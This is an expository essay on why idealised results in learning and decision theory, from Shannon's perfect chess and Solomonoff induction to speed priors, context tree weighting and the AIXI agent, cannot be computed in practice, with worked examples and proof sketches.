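# Theories that ignore computational constraints: why learning theory and decision theory produce elegant results that cannot be used

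## What it means for a theory to ignore the cost of computing

Learning theory is the mathematical study of how to draw general conclusions from data. Decision theory is the study of how to choose among options, especially when their outcomes are uncertain. Some of the best-known results in both fields concern an ideal reasoner with no limits on what it can compute. It can weigh every hypothesis, follow every plan to its end and see every logical consequence of what it believes. The theorems about such a reasoner are often short and very general, but nobody can carry out many of the procedures they describe, either because they would take longer than the age of the universe or because no computer program for them can exist.

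Chess illustrates the gap between an ideal procedure and a usable one. The ideal procedure can be described in a paragraph, but a machine that could beat the world champion came 47 years after the procedure was published.

### Chess from Shannon to Deep Blue

Claude Shannon (1950) explained in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* how a machine could in principle play perfectly. Chess involves no chance or hidden information, and its rules bring every game to an end. *The maximum length of a chess game under the 2023 FIDE Laws* (2026) proves that a game under the current rules of FIDE, the international chess federation, can last at most 17,697 plies (a ply is one move by one player). All possible games therefore form a finite tree, which branches at each position into the legal moves.

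A player can find the best move by working backward from the ends of the game tree. Every final position is a win for White, a draw or a win for Black. One turn earlier, the player to move picks the best available result, which settles the value of that earlier position. Repeating this step back to the start of the game shows that every chess position, including the opening one, is a forced win for White, a forced win for Black or a draw with correct play. Shannon described this as "of the nature of an existence theorem", since nobody had a practical way to find out which of the three a given position was.

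The obstacle is the size of the tree. A typical position offers about 30 legal moves, so one move by White and one reply by Black give roughly 1,000 possibilities. Over a game of 40 moves on each side, that makes 10¹²⁰ variations. Shannon wrote that a machine checking one variation per microsecond would need over 10⁹⁰ years for its first move. The division actually gives a much larger figure, about 3 × 10¹⁰⁶ years. Shannon also considered a dictionary that lists the right move for every position, which would need about 10⁴³ entries.

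Shannon then turned to imperfect play, in which the machine replaces the true value of a position with a rough score from a formula called an evaluation function. Shannon's example counts 9 points for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a bishop or knight and 1 for a pawn, subtracts half a point for each badly placed pawn, and adds a tenth of a point for each legal move available. The machine looks a few moves ahead, scores the positions it reaches, and works backward by the minimax rule, taking the highest score at White's turns and the lowest at Black's. Even a search of three moves for each side reaches about a billion positions, which takes more than 16 minutes at one per microsecond. The machine still plays badly, because the search may stop in the middle of an exchange of queens and count one side as a queen ahead. Shannon proposed following captures and checks until the position settled,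 and skipping moves that looked pointless. Human masters are far more selective. In an experiment Shannon cites, by the psychologist Adriaan de Groot, a master chose a move after considering 44 positions.

Others supplied further ideas. Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon wrote a program in 1958 that combined search with rules of thumb for cutting down the moves to explore, as the Computer History Museum's *The Minimax Algorithm and Alpha-Beta Pruning* recounts. John McCarthy had formulated alpha-beta pruning two years earlier, according to *The historical development of computer chess and its impact on artificial intelligence*. The idea is to stop examining a move once it is certain to be worse than one already in hand. Suppose the machine has established that White's first candidate move is worth +1, and that the first Black reply it tries against the second candidate scores −7.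 Black is free to choose that reply, so the second candidate is worth −7 at most, and Black's other replies no longer matter. The pruned search provably returns the same move as the full one. When it examines good moves first, it visits only about the square root of the number of positions, which lets a machine look roughly twice as far ahead in the same time. (The square root of 10¹²⁰ is 10⁶⁰, so perfect play stays out of reach.)

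When few pieces remain in a game, Shannon's backward calculation becomes feasible exactly as described. Programmers run it once and store the results. Deep Blue, IBM's chess machine, beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match in 1997. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) notes that the machine used a database of five-piece endings and some six-piece ones. The same technique helped researchers solve all of checkers, but chess remains unsolved.

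### Programs and running time

A program is a finite list of instructions. A universal machine is a fixed computer that can run any program, given the program's text as input; an ordinary laptop is one, apart from its limited memory. A problem is computable if some program stops with the right answer on every input, however long that takes. Otherwise it is uncomputable.

In 1936, Alan Turing found the classic uncomputable problem, which is to decide whether a given program will ever stop on a given input. If a program H could always decide this, a programmer could use it to write another program, D. D reads a program's text, uses H to find out whether that program stops when its input is its own text, and does the opposite: D runs forever if H answers yes and stops if H answers no. When D is run on its own text, it stops exactly when H answers that it does not, so H is wrong about D, and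 no such H can exist. Running a program and waiting settles the question only if the program stops, because a program that is still running after a million years may stop later.

For computable problems, the concern is time, which computer scientists measure by how the number of steps grows with the size of the input, n. In polynomial time, the number of steps grows like a fixed power of n, such as n² or n³. In exponential time, it grows like 2ⁿ, so each extra unit of input doubles the number of steps. The last column of the table assumes a billion steps per second.

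| n | n² steps | n³ steps | 2ⁿ steps | Time for 2ⁿ steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 1,024 | about a microsecond |
| 50 | 2,500 | 125,000 | 1.1 × 10¹⁵ | 13 days |
| 100 | 10,000 | 1,000,000 | 1.3 × 10³⁰ | 40 trillion years |

When running time grows as 2ⁿ, a computer a thousand times as fast can handle inputs only about ten units larger in the same time. A problem is intractable if it is computable but every known method takes time that grows faster than any polynomial.

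For many important problems, nobody has proved that a fast method is impossible, and the evidence that they are hard is indirect. In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026), the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. A proposed group is easy to check because it contains only 44,850 pairs, but there are more than 10²²⁰⁰ groups of 300 among three billion people, and nobody knows a method significantly faster than trying them all. NP is the class of problems whose proposed solutions a computer can check in polynomial time, and P is the class it can solve in polynomial time. A problem is NP-hard if it is at least as hard as every problem in NP, so a polynomial-time method for it would give one for every problem in NP and prove that P = NP. Whether P = NP is still an open question,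 but *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets too dangerous* (Basu and Sabin, 2026) reports that most computer scientists believe the two classes differ.

These categories match practical difficulty only loosely. Fortnow points out that P might equal NP through an algorithm too slow for anyone to use, or that P and NP might differ while existing programs still handle the cases people care about. The second is possible because NP-hardness concerns the worst inputs, and the inputs that turn up in practice may be much easier. In the Facebook example, if the group size is fixed at 300, trying every group among n people takes on the order of n³⁰⁰ steps, which is technically polynomial. The problem is NP-hard only when the group size is part of the input.

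Asymptotic notation is the usual shorthand for such growth rates. A method takes O(n²) steps if, for all large enough n, the number of steps is at most some constant times n². The notation omits both the constant and how large n must be. A method that takes 10¹⁰⁰ × n steps is O(n), the same class as reading the input once, with a hidden constant of 10¹⁰⁰.

*A new metric for evaluating the performance and complexity of computer programs* (2025) observes that exhaustive search of chess takes constant time, O(1), because the number of possible games on the ordinary board is fixed. This classification is absurd, and an informative one requires letting the board grow. Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved in 1981 that perfect play on an n × n board requires time exponential in n, a theorem that *Compressed Game Solving* (2024) cites. The result does not depend on whether P equals NP.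 However, it applies to the whole family of growing boards and leaves open whether a shortcut exists for the 8 × 8 board.

### Updating beliefs and choosing actions

Much of what follows builds on two definitions. A prior is the set of probabilities that a reasoner gives to the competing hypotheses before seeing some data. Bayesian updating is the rule for revising them: multiply the prior probability of each hypothesis by the probability it gave to the data, then rescale so that the results add up to 1. In symbols, for a hypothesis h and data d,

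P(h | d) = P(d | h) P(h) / Σ P(d | h′) P(h′),

where the sum runs over all the hypotheses h′. Suppose a coin is either fair or two-headed, with a prior of ½ for each, and three tosses all come up heads. A fair coin does this with probability ⅛ and a two-headed one with probability 1. The products are 1/16 and 1/2, so the probability that the coin is fair falls to 1/9.

With two hypotheses, this sum is easy to do in your head. If each hypothesis is a combination of 100 yes-or-no features, the sum has 2¹⁰⁰ terms, and the table above gives the time needed to add them one by one. Special structure in the problem often allows a shortcut, but the rule does not include one.

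Expected utility is the matching definition for choice. Utility is a number that measures how good an outcome is for the person choosing. If an option P leads to outcomes x₁, …, xₙ with probabilities p₁, …, pₙ, its expected utility is

V(P) = Σ pᵢ u(xᵢ),

and the rule is to choose an option for which V is highest. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* illustrates it with a gamble that loses €10 or wins €20 with equal chances. If utility is simply money, the gamble is worth +€5, and it beats one with the same prizes and a two-thirds chance of losing, which is worth nothing.

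Here the options, outcomes and probabilities are given in advance and the list is short. But someone choosing a plan of 40 steps, with 30 possibilities at each step, has about 10⁵⁹ plans to compare. The perfectly rational agent of economics is assumed to make such comparisons without effort. Herbert Simon, who helped write the 1958 chess program, opposed this idealisation and called his alternative bounded rationality.

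### Four ways for a result to be unusable

A result about an ideal reasoner can fail in practice for quite different reasons, and the remedy depends on the reason.

A theory may prescribe something that no program can compute. Solomonoff induction, a prediction method that treats every possible program as a candidate explanation of the data, is uncomputable in this sense. More computing power would not help, so it can only be approximated.

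Perfect chess fails for a different reason. A competent student could write the program in an afternoon, but in practice it would never finish running. In such cases it might help to find a faster algorithm, or to handle only easier inputs, as endgame databases do.

Other methods are fast only asymptotically. A method that takes 10¹⁰⁰ × n steps is faster than one that takes 2ⁿ steps only once n passes about 340, and by then both need more than 10¹⁰² steps. The theorem that ranks the first method as faster is true, but it is no use for choosing a method to run on a real input.

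The last kind of failure occurs when a theory contains a term that nobody has specified well enough to compute. It is easier to miss because the formulas look complete. "Choose the move that gives a reasonable opponent the most trouble" is sensible advice, but no one can program it before deciding what a reasonable opponent is and how to measure trouble. Some decision theories depend on a term that is even harder to specify, namely what would have happened if a fixed calculation had come out differently. A faster computer wouldn't help, because there is no program yet for it to run. Shannon's exhaustive search, by contrast, is fully specified, although it would take far too long to run.

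### The price of the answer, or the answer itself

In each of these theories, leaving out computation may change only how much computing it takes to reach the answer, or it may also change the answer itself. Chess provides evidence for both.

Alpha-beta pruning returns the same move as the full search with less computation, so the ideal procedure is exactly the right standard for the practical one. Shannon also based the design of a workable program on the ideal. It uses the same minimax rule but stops the search early and substitutes estimates for the true values. Researchers disagree about how far that success carries over to other problems, and therefore about the value of unbounded analysis, the study of what a program would do if it had as much computing power as it needed.

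Limits on computation change how a chess position should be evaluated. An exact evaluation has only three possible values: win, draw or loss. Shannon's approximate one has a more or less continuous range, which he thought was right because a player who makes mistakes will find it easy to win with an extra queen but may find it very hard with an extra pawn. For the "unlimited intellect assumed in the theory of games", the smallest winning advantage is as good as mate in one. Shannon wrote that two such players would sit down, survey the pieces for a moment, and then either one would resign or they would agree to a draw.

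Suppose White has two moves available. One gives checkmate at once, and the other leads to a position that White can win only by finding sixty precise moves in a row. Both moves have the same value under the exact evaluation, so a perfect player could play either, but a human player or Deep Blue should play the checkmate. The same problem can arise at the first move of the game. If the opening position is a draw, as Shannon suspected from the record of master play, then every first move that keeps the draw has the same exact value, and a player who hopes to beat a fallible opponent has to choose among them on grounds that the perfect theory leaves out.

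## Solomonoff induction, a universal predictor that cannot be run

In 1964 the American mathematician Ray Solomonoff proposed a method for predicting any sequence that a computer program could produce. Solomonoff induction treats every program as a hypothesis about the data, gives shorter programs more weight, and revises the weights by Bayes' rule as data arrive. Its guarantee is very broad and takes only a few lines to prove. The proof doesn't depend on how long the calculation takes, and no program can carry out the method.

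### A mixture of all programs

The task is to predict a sequence of bits, one at a time. After each bit, the predictor assigns a probability to the next one. Text, images and measurements fit this form because computers store them as bits.

Log loss measures how well the predictor does. If the predictor gave probability p to the bit that came next, its loss is −log₂ p bits. The loss is zero for a probability of 1, one bit for ½ and three bits for ⅛. Probabilities multiply along a sequence, so losses add, and the total loss on a sequence x is −log₂ of the probability the predictor gave to x as a whole.

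Now take a list of hypotheses μ₁, μ₂, …, each of which gives a probability to every finite sequence, and attach to each a positive weight w(i) so that the weights sum to at most 1. The mixture is their weighted average,

ξ(x) = Σ w(i) μᵢ(x),

and it predicts that the next bit is 1 with probability ξ(x1)/ξ(x), where x1 means x followed by a 1. This is Bayesian updating with the weights as the prior. The guarantee, as Sterkenburg (2026) presents it in *Solomonoff Induction*, follows from the fact that no term in the sum is negative. The whole sum is therefore at least as large as any one term, so ξ(x) ≥ w(i) μᵢ(x). Taking negative logarithms of both sides gives

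−log ξ(x) ≤ −log μᵢ(x) − log w(i).

The left side is the mixture's total loss, and −log μᵢ(x) is the loss of hypothesis i, so the mixture's regret against hypothesis i is at most −log w(i). The bound holds for every sequence of every length, even one chosen by an adversary.

The coin from the earlier example, either fair or two-headed with a prior of ½ for each, illustrates the bound. The mixture gives three heads in a row a probability of ½ × 1 + ½ × ⅛ = 9/16, a loss of 0.83 bits, while the two-headed hypothesis loses nothing. The mixture's probability for a run of heads stays above ½ however long the run is, so its total loss never reaches −log ½, which is one bit.

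Solomonoff's hypotheses are programs, and a program of length ℓ bits gets weight 2^−ℓ. These weights sum to at most 1 if no program is the beginning of another, which a suitable programming language can ensure. If the true source of the data has a 100-bit program, that program has weight 2^−100, and the mixture's total loss exceeds the true source's by at most 100 bits, however long the sequence. If the source is also deterministic, the true program has zero loss, so the mixture can give the correct next bit a probability of ½ or less at most 100 times.

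A hundred bits is about the length of 13 typed characters, but there are about 2.5 × 10³⁰ bit strings up to that length. A computer that performs 10¹⁸ steps a second would need about 80,000 years to run each of them for a single step, which is too little to predict anything.

### Putnam's diagonal argument

More computing power would not be enough to run a universal predictor. In 1963 the philosopher Hilary Putnam published an argument against Rudolf Carnap's attempt to reduce inductive reasoning to formal rules, and the argument applies to every universal predictor.

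No computable predictor can succeed on all computable sequences. For any computable predictor p, a program can start with the empty sequence and repeatedly append whichever bit p gives the lower probability (0 in case of a tie). This sequence is computable because p is. But p gives each of its bits a probability of at most ½, so p loses at least n bits in the first n predictions, while a predictor that runs the program for the sequence loses nothing. The mixture over all computable hypotheses succeeds on all computable sequences, with a bounded loss on each, so it cannot be computable.

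Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) point out in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* that adding the winning rival to p's list of hypotheses does not help for long, because the enlarged predictor has a new rival of the same kind. Adding many such rivals makes the predictor drastically slower. They also note that the rival takes only about as long to run as the predictor it defeats, so the argument does not depend on exotic sequences that are slow to compute.

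### Solomonoff and Levin's way around the argument

Building the mixture directly requires a list of all the programs that define a proper hypothesis, meaning those that return a probability for every sequence. No program can produce that list, for much the same reason that no program can solve the halting problem. It is easy to list all programs, including those that run forever on some sequences, so Solomonoff's idea was to include them all in the mixture. Leonid Levin made this idea rigorous around 1970.

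Imagine a universal machine that reads its program from a stream of coin tosses. M(x) is the probability that its output begins with x:

M(x) = Σ 2^−|p|,

where |p| is the length of p in bits and the sum runs over the programs p whose output begins with x. Troiani and Murfet (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals*, observe that a string is likely under M when it has many short explanations. Some of the programs print a fixed sequence. Others go on reading coin tosses and use them to imitate a random source.

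Because some programs print x and then stall, the probabilities of x0 and x1 can add up to less than the probability of x, which makes M a semimeasure. M is also lower semicomputable, meaning that a computer can approximate it from below. The computer runs all programs in parallel, a few steps each in turn, and adds 2^−|p| to its estimate whenever a program p prints x. The estimate never falls and converges to M(x), but nobody can tell how close it is at a given moment. M is a mixture of all lower semicomputable semimeasures and is itself one of them. This class therefore contains a universal element, which Putnam's argument ruled out for the class of computable predictors.

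A prediction, however, is a ratio, M(x1)/M(x), and the estimates of both parts keep rising, so the estimated ratio can move in either direction and is never guaranteed to be a lower bound. Suppose the current estimates are 0.02 and 0.04, so the probability that the next bit is 1 is estimated at 0.5. If the computer then finds a program of weight 0.01 that prints x followed by 0, the ratio falls to 0.02/0.05, or 0.4. If it later finds a program of weight 0.03 that prints x followed by 1, the ratio rises to 0.05/0.08, or 0.625.

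Jan Leike and Marcus Hutter first proved in 2015 that no scheme can approximate the predictions from below, and Sterkenburg gives a shorter proof. Suppose such a scheme existed. We could write 1s until the scheme certifies that the predicted probability of another 1 is above ½. This must happen eventually, because a sequence that continues with 1s forever is computable and the predictor learns all computable sequences. We then write a 0, go back to writing 1s until the scheme certifies this again, and repeat the process forever. The resulting sequence is computable, but the predictor favors 1 just before each of infinitely many 0s, so it never learns the sequence, which is a contradiction.

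Anyone who uses M has to stop the calculation at some point and act on the current estimate. Sterkenburg argues that if a program decides when to stop, the whole procedure is a computable predictor and fails by Putnam's argument, and that if no program can make that decision, nobody could follow the procedure.

### Occam's razor and the choice of machine

Advocates of the theory say its weights provide a mathematical foundation for Occam's razor, the maxim that one should prefer simple explanations. They also treat the predictor as what Solomonoff called a "gold standard" that practical learning methods should approach. Sterkenburg disputes both claims.

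The regret bound holds for any positive weights, so the method succeeds because every hypothesis has some weight, not because it prefers short programs. Since the weights cannot total more than 1, almost all hypotheses in an infinite list must have tiny weights, but the proof does not determine which ones should have large weights. Sterkenburg also shows that the same class of predictors arises when the universal machine reads biased coin tosses, even though a program's length then no longer fixes its weight.

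Program length also depends on the programming language. If a translator of c bits lets machine U run programs written for machine V, then translating a program from V to U adds at most c bits. This invariance theorem is the usual reason for treating Kolmogorov complexity as objective. The constant c does not grow with the data, but it can be arbitrarily large. An engineer could design a universal machine on which the one-bit program "1" prints the whole of *Hamlet*, and any other program works as usual after an initial 0. As a sequence grows, the difference in its complexity per symbol between two fixed machines shrinks to zero. But real data are always finite, and the difference in complexity for a particular finite sequence can be arbitrarily large, depending on which machines are chosen.

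This freedom weakens the idea that Solomonoff induction is a gold standard. For any computable prediction method, one can choose a universal machine and a running-time limit that make the method count as an approximation of Solomonoff induction. Every such approximation also loses the universal guarantee that made the ideal attractive. On Sterkenburg's account, only the advice to consider as many hypotheses as possible remains, and one must still decide which assumptions suit the problem.

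Ebtekar and colleagues agree that there is no absolute simplicity, but they think the theory still holds without it. They give the example of a function on the numbers 0 to 18 that returns 4 for 4, 8 for 8 and 11 for 11. Most people would guess that it returns 0 for 0, but the formula x³ − 4x² − 6x + 9, taken modulo 19, fits the same three points and returns 9. Counting the functions does not favor either answer, because for each possible value at 0, exactly 19¹⁵ functions fit the data. Past experience with other functions does not help either, because the same count applies when generalizing from old problems to new ones. The predictor therefore has to start with some preference, and they propose preferring methods that are accessible, meaning that a short program can reach them from the information the predictor already has.

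In their version, the universal machine can read from a store q, which might hold the contents of a computer's disks and a copy of the web. If a more convenient programming language exists, q contains it, so the choice of the underlying machine matters little. They prove that this predictor's regret against any rival is at most a constant plus the number of bits of information about the data that the rival's code contains and q lacks. A rival can therefore do much better only if its code was, in effect, written with knowledge of the data that q lacks.

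This seems to be a good reply to the objection about machines, at least for a predictor that can actually draw on everything its designers know. It does not answer the objection about computation, because the short programs may run for any length of time. The paper remarks that, with infinite computation, perhaps even Plato could have discovered the transformer, the neural network design behind today's language models. Accessibility here is measured in bits of information, regardless of how many steps the computation takes. The result is a standard for how much a reasoner could learn from given data, and the paper recommends it as a target mainly for systems with far more computing power than their rivals.

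### Repairs that charge for time

Levin suggested a way to count the steps. The time-penalised complexity of a string x is

Kt(x) = min over p of [ |p| + log t(p, x) ],

where t(p, x) is the number of steps that program p takes to print x. Each doubling of the running time costs as much as one extra bit of program. A 100-bit program that needs a trillion steps scores about 140, so it beats a 200-bit program that finishes almost at once. Unlike Kolmogorov complexity, Kt is computable. A program that contains x and copies it out sets an upper limit on the score, and only finitely many combinations of length and time lie below that limit. (The same trade-off underlies Levin's universal search, a general method for solving problems.)

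Jürgen Schmidhuber turned this idea into a predictor in 2002. The speed prior comes from a procedure that runs in phases: in phase i, every program of length |p| up to i gets 2^(i−|p|) steps. Up to a constant factor, the speed prior gives x the probability Σ 2^(−2|p|)/t(p, x). Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, introduced a variant that follows Kt more directly,

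S_Kt(x) = Σ 2^−|p| / t(p, x),

and worked out how well both predict and how long they take to compute.

They proved that S_Kt learns to predict every source whose probabilities a program can estimate in polynomial time to within a constant factor. Its expected extra log loss after n bits grows no faster than log n, while Solomonoff's stays below a constant. On a deterministic sequence it makes at most on the order of log n errors. For Schmidhuber's original prior, they could prove such a bound only for deterministic sequences.

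Still, neither prior is practical. The known method for computing Schmidhuber's takes exponential time, and the one for S_Kt takes doubly exponential time, growing like 2 to the power 2ⁿ, which is about 10³⁰⁸ at n = 10. Filan and colleagues also proved that no polynomial-time method can exist, by applying Putnam's argument to programs with a time limit. If a polynomial-time program could compute S_Kt, even approximately, then polynomial time would also be enough to compute the sequence whose next symbol is always the one the program gives the lower probability. By the loss bound, S_Kt makes about log n errors on such a sequence, but by construction it makes n. A predictor that learns everything in such a class must be outside the class, whether the class is "computable" or "computable in polynomial time".

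If a sequence is computable in polynomial time, Schmidhuber's prior can also predict it in polynomial time, while S_Kt still takes exponential time. A 1989 construction by Vladimir Vovk always runs in polynomial time, but its user has to limit the complexity and running time of the sources in advance, and it can miss any source beyond that limit.

Context tree weighting gives up far more generality but is a usable algorithm. Frans Willems, Yuri Shtarkov and Tjalling Tjalkens published it in 1995. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (2023) describes it as mixing the predictions of many Markov models. A Markov model predicts the next bit from the last few bits, and in this method the number of bits used may vary. For example, a model might use only the last bit if that bit was a 1, but the last two bits if it was a 0. With a memory of at most five bits, there are 458,330 possible rules for how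 many bits to use, and each further bit of memory roughly squares that number.

The method averages over all of them exactly without listing them. It counts the 0s and 1s that have followed each context, meaning each string of recent bits up to a maximum length D. It then computes a probability for each context by averaging two numbers, an estimate from that context's own counts and the product of the probabilities for the two contexts one bit longer. A new bit changes the numbers for only D + 1 contexts, so each prediction takes time proportional to D. Compared with a model with S contexts, after n bits the mixture loses at most 2S − 1 bits because the relevant contexts are unknown, plus roughly ½ log n bits per context because the probabilities are unknown.

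Context tree weighting applies Solomonoff's mixture argument to a class with enough structure to allow a shortcut, but it misses some simple patterns as a result. For example, a very short program generates the sequence with 1s at positions 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, and 0s elsewhere. Once the gaps are longer than D, context tree weighting cannot anticipate any further 1.

| Method | Sources it is proved to learn | Extra log loss after n bits | Computing time |
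|---|---|---|---|
| Solomonoff induction | all computable sources | constant | uncomputable |
| S_Kt | sources estimable in polynomial time | order of log n | at most doubly exponential, never polynomial |
| Schmidhuber's speed prior | polynomial-time sequences without randomness | order of log n | at most exponential, not polynomial in general |
| Context tree weighting | sources with a memory of at most D bits | about ½ log n per context | proportional to n × D |

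### Legg's limit on simple predictors

Solomonoff's predictor can be defined in one line. Shane Legg's *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006) shows that no simple computable predictor can be nearly as general. Legg counts a predictor as learning a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes on it. Any computable predictor that learns all sequences of Kolmogorov complexity up to n must have complexity of at least about n.

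The proof adds a count of program length to Putnam's argument. The sequence that defeats a predictor p can be generated by p plus a short, fixed piece of code, so it is at most slightly more complex than p. If p learns every sequence of complexity up to n, the sequence that defeats it must have complexity above n, so p's own complexity can fall only slightly below n.

The word "all" matters because simple predictors can learn some very complex sequences. For example, the rule "always predict 0" learns a sequence that starts with a million random bits and continues with 0s forever. Legg also proved that predictors this powerful exist with complexity only slightly above n. But for large n, probably on the order of 1,000, no fixed system of mathematical axioms can prove that any particular program is one of them. If such a proof existed, a short program could find it and print the predictor,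 which would give that predictor a short description after all.

How much this matters in practice depends on running time. Legg shows that a single small predictor learns every sequence whose nth bit takes fewer than 2ⁿ steps to compute, so nobody could generate the sequences that require complex predictors at length. But that small predictor works by running all programs of up to n bits for 2ⁿ⁺¹ steps each, or about 5 × 10³⁰ steps by the 50th bit. If the measure of complexity also includes running time, the theorem applies again, because flipping a predictor's output takes almost no extra computation, so a fast predictor that learns all quickly computable sequences up to a given complexity still cannot be simple.

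The forum essay *Paradigms for computation* suggests that large language models get around this limit because training makes them complex. The training procedure may be short, but the trained model has learned from a huge amount of data before its first prediction in use. Legg's adversary would need a copy of the trained model, so the program for the defeating sequence would be just as long as the model.

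### Neural networks as approximate universal predictors

Neural networks have overtaken methods like context tree weighting at predicting text. *An Introduction to Compression-Based Machine Learning* (2026) reports that neural methods lead both the Hutter Prize, a contest to compress a gigabyte of Wikipedia, and the Large Text Compression Benchmark. Predicting text well is equivalent to compressing it well, because a standard coding technique can use a predictor whose total log loss on a text is L bits to compress that text to about L bits. Some researchers think these networks are approaching Solomonoff's ideal.

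The idea has some theoretical support. Training a network to predict sequences means lowering its average log loss. If the training sequences come from sources drawn at random with probabilities w(i), the predictor with the lowest average loss is the mixture ξ. Grau-Moya, Genewein, Hutter and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Universal Predictors*, applied this by training networks on the output of random programs of limited length and running time. They concluded that such data can teach a network general prediction strategies.

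Later work builds on this idea. *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining* (2025) takes Solomonoff induction as its stated ideal and uses a neural network to approximate the best possible compressor for visual puzzles. *Learning to Learn a Language* (2026) replaces random programs with a narrower source of synthetic sequences, which share some statistics with text but contain no words or grammar. A transformer trained only on these sequences learns what it knows of natural language from its context. This is evidence that a network can apply learning skills to data it has never seen, but the designers chose the synthetic source with language in mind, so little can be concluded about universality.

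*Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* (2025) makes the boldest claim in its title. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) replies that low loss is compatible with Solomonoff induction but does not establish it, because any good predictor exploits statistical regularities. One would have to show that the model weights programs by 2^−length, which compression scores do not show. Ebtekar and colleagues, who are sympathetic to the claim, add that training on the output of random programs cannot by itself explain success on new inputs, since many different functions fit the same training data. Part of the explanation must be a bias that the network has before training. A 2025 experiment by Chris Mingard and colleagues found such a bias in networks with random weights, which compute simple functions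 far more often than complex ones, where "simple" means easy for a common compression algorithm to shorten. Sterkenburg considers the finding interesting but sees no reason to identify this kind of simplicity with Solomonoff's.

Any computable method approximates Solomonoff induction for some choice of machine, so the claim that a network does so needs a measure of how close the approximation is and how much the remaining gap worsens predictions. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (Li and Teng, 2026) provides both. If a network's average log loss, over sources drawn from the universal prior, is within η bits of the ideal predictor's, then its extra squared prediction error, averaged over the same sources, is at most about 0.7η. A nearly perfect approximation is therefore nearly as good as the ideal on average. For a single source of complexity K, however, the extra error can be as large as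 a constant times η × 2^K.

The proof constructs a predictor that fails only after a rare string. Suppose a source without randomness begins with a string to which the ideal predictor gives a probability of 2⁻³⁰, about one in a billion. The constructed predictor matches the ideal one except that, after this string, it treats the next ten million bits as coin tosses. Each altered prediction adds at most one bit of loss, but the string is so improbable under the ideal predictor that the average loss, weighted by that predictor's probabilities, rises by less than 0.01 bits. On this source, however, the string always appears, and the constructed predictor's total squared error is about five million. If the source's own weight is also about 2⁻³⁰, the ideal predictor's total squared error there is at most about 21.

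Solomonoff's guarantee for each individual source therefore does not carry over to a predictor that matches the ideal closely on average. Changing the universal machine makes the problem worse. If translating between two machines costs c bits, Li and Teng's bound on the average error under the new machine's prior contains the term 4^c × η. They also describe a partial remedy, in which a developer reserves a fraction λ of the training data for an important family of sources. The penalty averaged over that family is then on the order of log(1/λ) + η/λ, however rare the family was originally. But the developer has to decide beforehand which families are important, which a universal predictor was meant to make unnecessary.

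## AIXI, an optimal agent built on that predictor

Solomonoff's predictor has no effect on the sequence it predicts. In 2000 Marcus Hutter extended it to an agent, meaning a system that acts on its environment and receives rewards. The agent, AIXI, uses a universal mixture of programs to predict what would follow from each course of action, and takes the action with the highest expected total reward. The definition again fits on one line, but choosing actions is harder to compute than prediction, and the theory's best guarantee no longer holds when the system can act.

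### One formula for learning and planning

At each time step t, the agent takes an action aₜ and receives a percept eₜ, which consists of an observation and a reward rₜ. There are finitely many possible actions and percepts, and the agent plans up to a final step m. Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, defines AIXI's choice at step t as

argmax(aₜ) Σ(eₜ) max(aₜ₊₁) Σ(eₜ₊₁) … max(aₘ) Σ(eₘ) [rₜ + … + rₘ] ξ(e₁…eₘ | a₁…aₘ).

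The last factor is the mixture,

ξ(e₁…eₘ | a₁…aₘ) = Σ 2^−ℓ(q),

where ℓ(q) is the length of program q in bits, and the sum runs over the programs that output the percepts e₁…eₘ when a universal machine runs them with the actions a₁…aₘ as input. Each program is a possible environment. The actions and percepts before step t are the ones that actually occurred, so a program that would have produced a different history contributes nothing.

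The rest of the formula resembles Shannon's backward calculation for chess. Σ(eₜ) adds up the results over every possible percept, max(aₜ₊₁) takes the best next action once that percept is known, and argmax(aₜ) returns the best first action instead of its value. AIXI takes a weighted average instead of assuming the worst reply, as minimax does, because an environment need not be hostile.

Suppose an agent has two levers, and only two programs fit its history. One program is one bit shorter than the other, so their rescaled weights are ⅔ and ⅓. Lever A gives a reward of ½ under both programs. Lever B gives nothing under the shorter program and 1 under the longer one. With one pull left, the expected reward is ½ for A and ⅓ for B. With three pulls left, pulling A every time gives a total of 1½, but trying B first gives an expected total of 1⅔. With probability ⅓, B gives a reward and the agent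 keeps pulling it, for a total of 3. With probability ⅔, B gives nothing and the agent switches to A, for a total of 1. AIXI therefore tries B first, without needing a separate rule for exploration. With two pulls left, starting with either lever gives an expected total of 1, and such ties turn out to be a problem.

### The sense in which AIXI is optimal

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) states that no agent has a higher expected reward than AIXI when averaged over all computable environments using the universal weights. Another agent may well do better in a particular environment. An agent's average is its Legg–Hutter score, which Shane Legg and Hutter proposed in 2007 as a measure of intelligence.

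This is weaker than the guarantee for prediction, which holds for each source separately. Hutter uses two environments to show that no agent can have a comparable guarantee. In the first, an opening action of 1 brings a reward of 1 forever, and an opening action of 0 brings nothing forever. In the second, the rewards are swapped. Both environments have very short programs, yet either opening action earns nothing in one of them. A predictor still sees the correct bit after a wrong guess, but an agent sees only the results of the actions it took, and it cannot always undo them. Hutter still wrote "We expect AIXI to be universally optimal", as a claim rather than a theorem.

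One part of Solomonoff's result still holds for AIXI. The agent learns to predict the rewards of its own behaviour, though it may never learn what rewards other behaviour would have brought.

### Why planning is further from computable than prediction

Planning takes a lot of computation even when the agent knows its environment completely. With 4 actions, 16 percepts and 10 steps to go, the tree of possible futures has 64¹⁰ branches, or about 10¹⁸. Leike and Hutter (2015) prove in *On the Computability of AIXI* that when the environment is unknown, no program can carry out AIXI's policy on any universal machine.

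The proof adapts the diagonal argument to actions. If a program could compute AIXI's policy, another program could simulate it and act as an environment that gives a reward of 0 as long as the agent does what AIXI would do, and 1 at every step after the first deviation. AIXI learns to predict its rewards, so its expected reward in this environment falls toward zero. But this environment is one of the programs in the mixture, with some fixed weight w, so the expected reward for deviating is always at least w. AIXI would eventually have to depart from its own policy, which is a contradiction.

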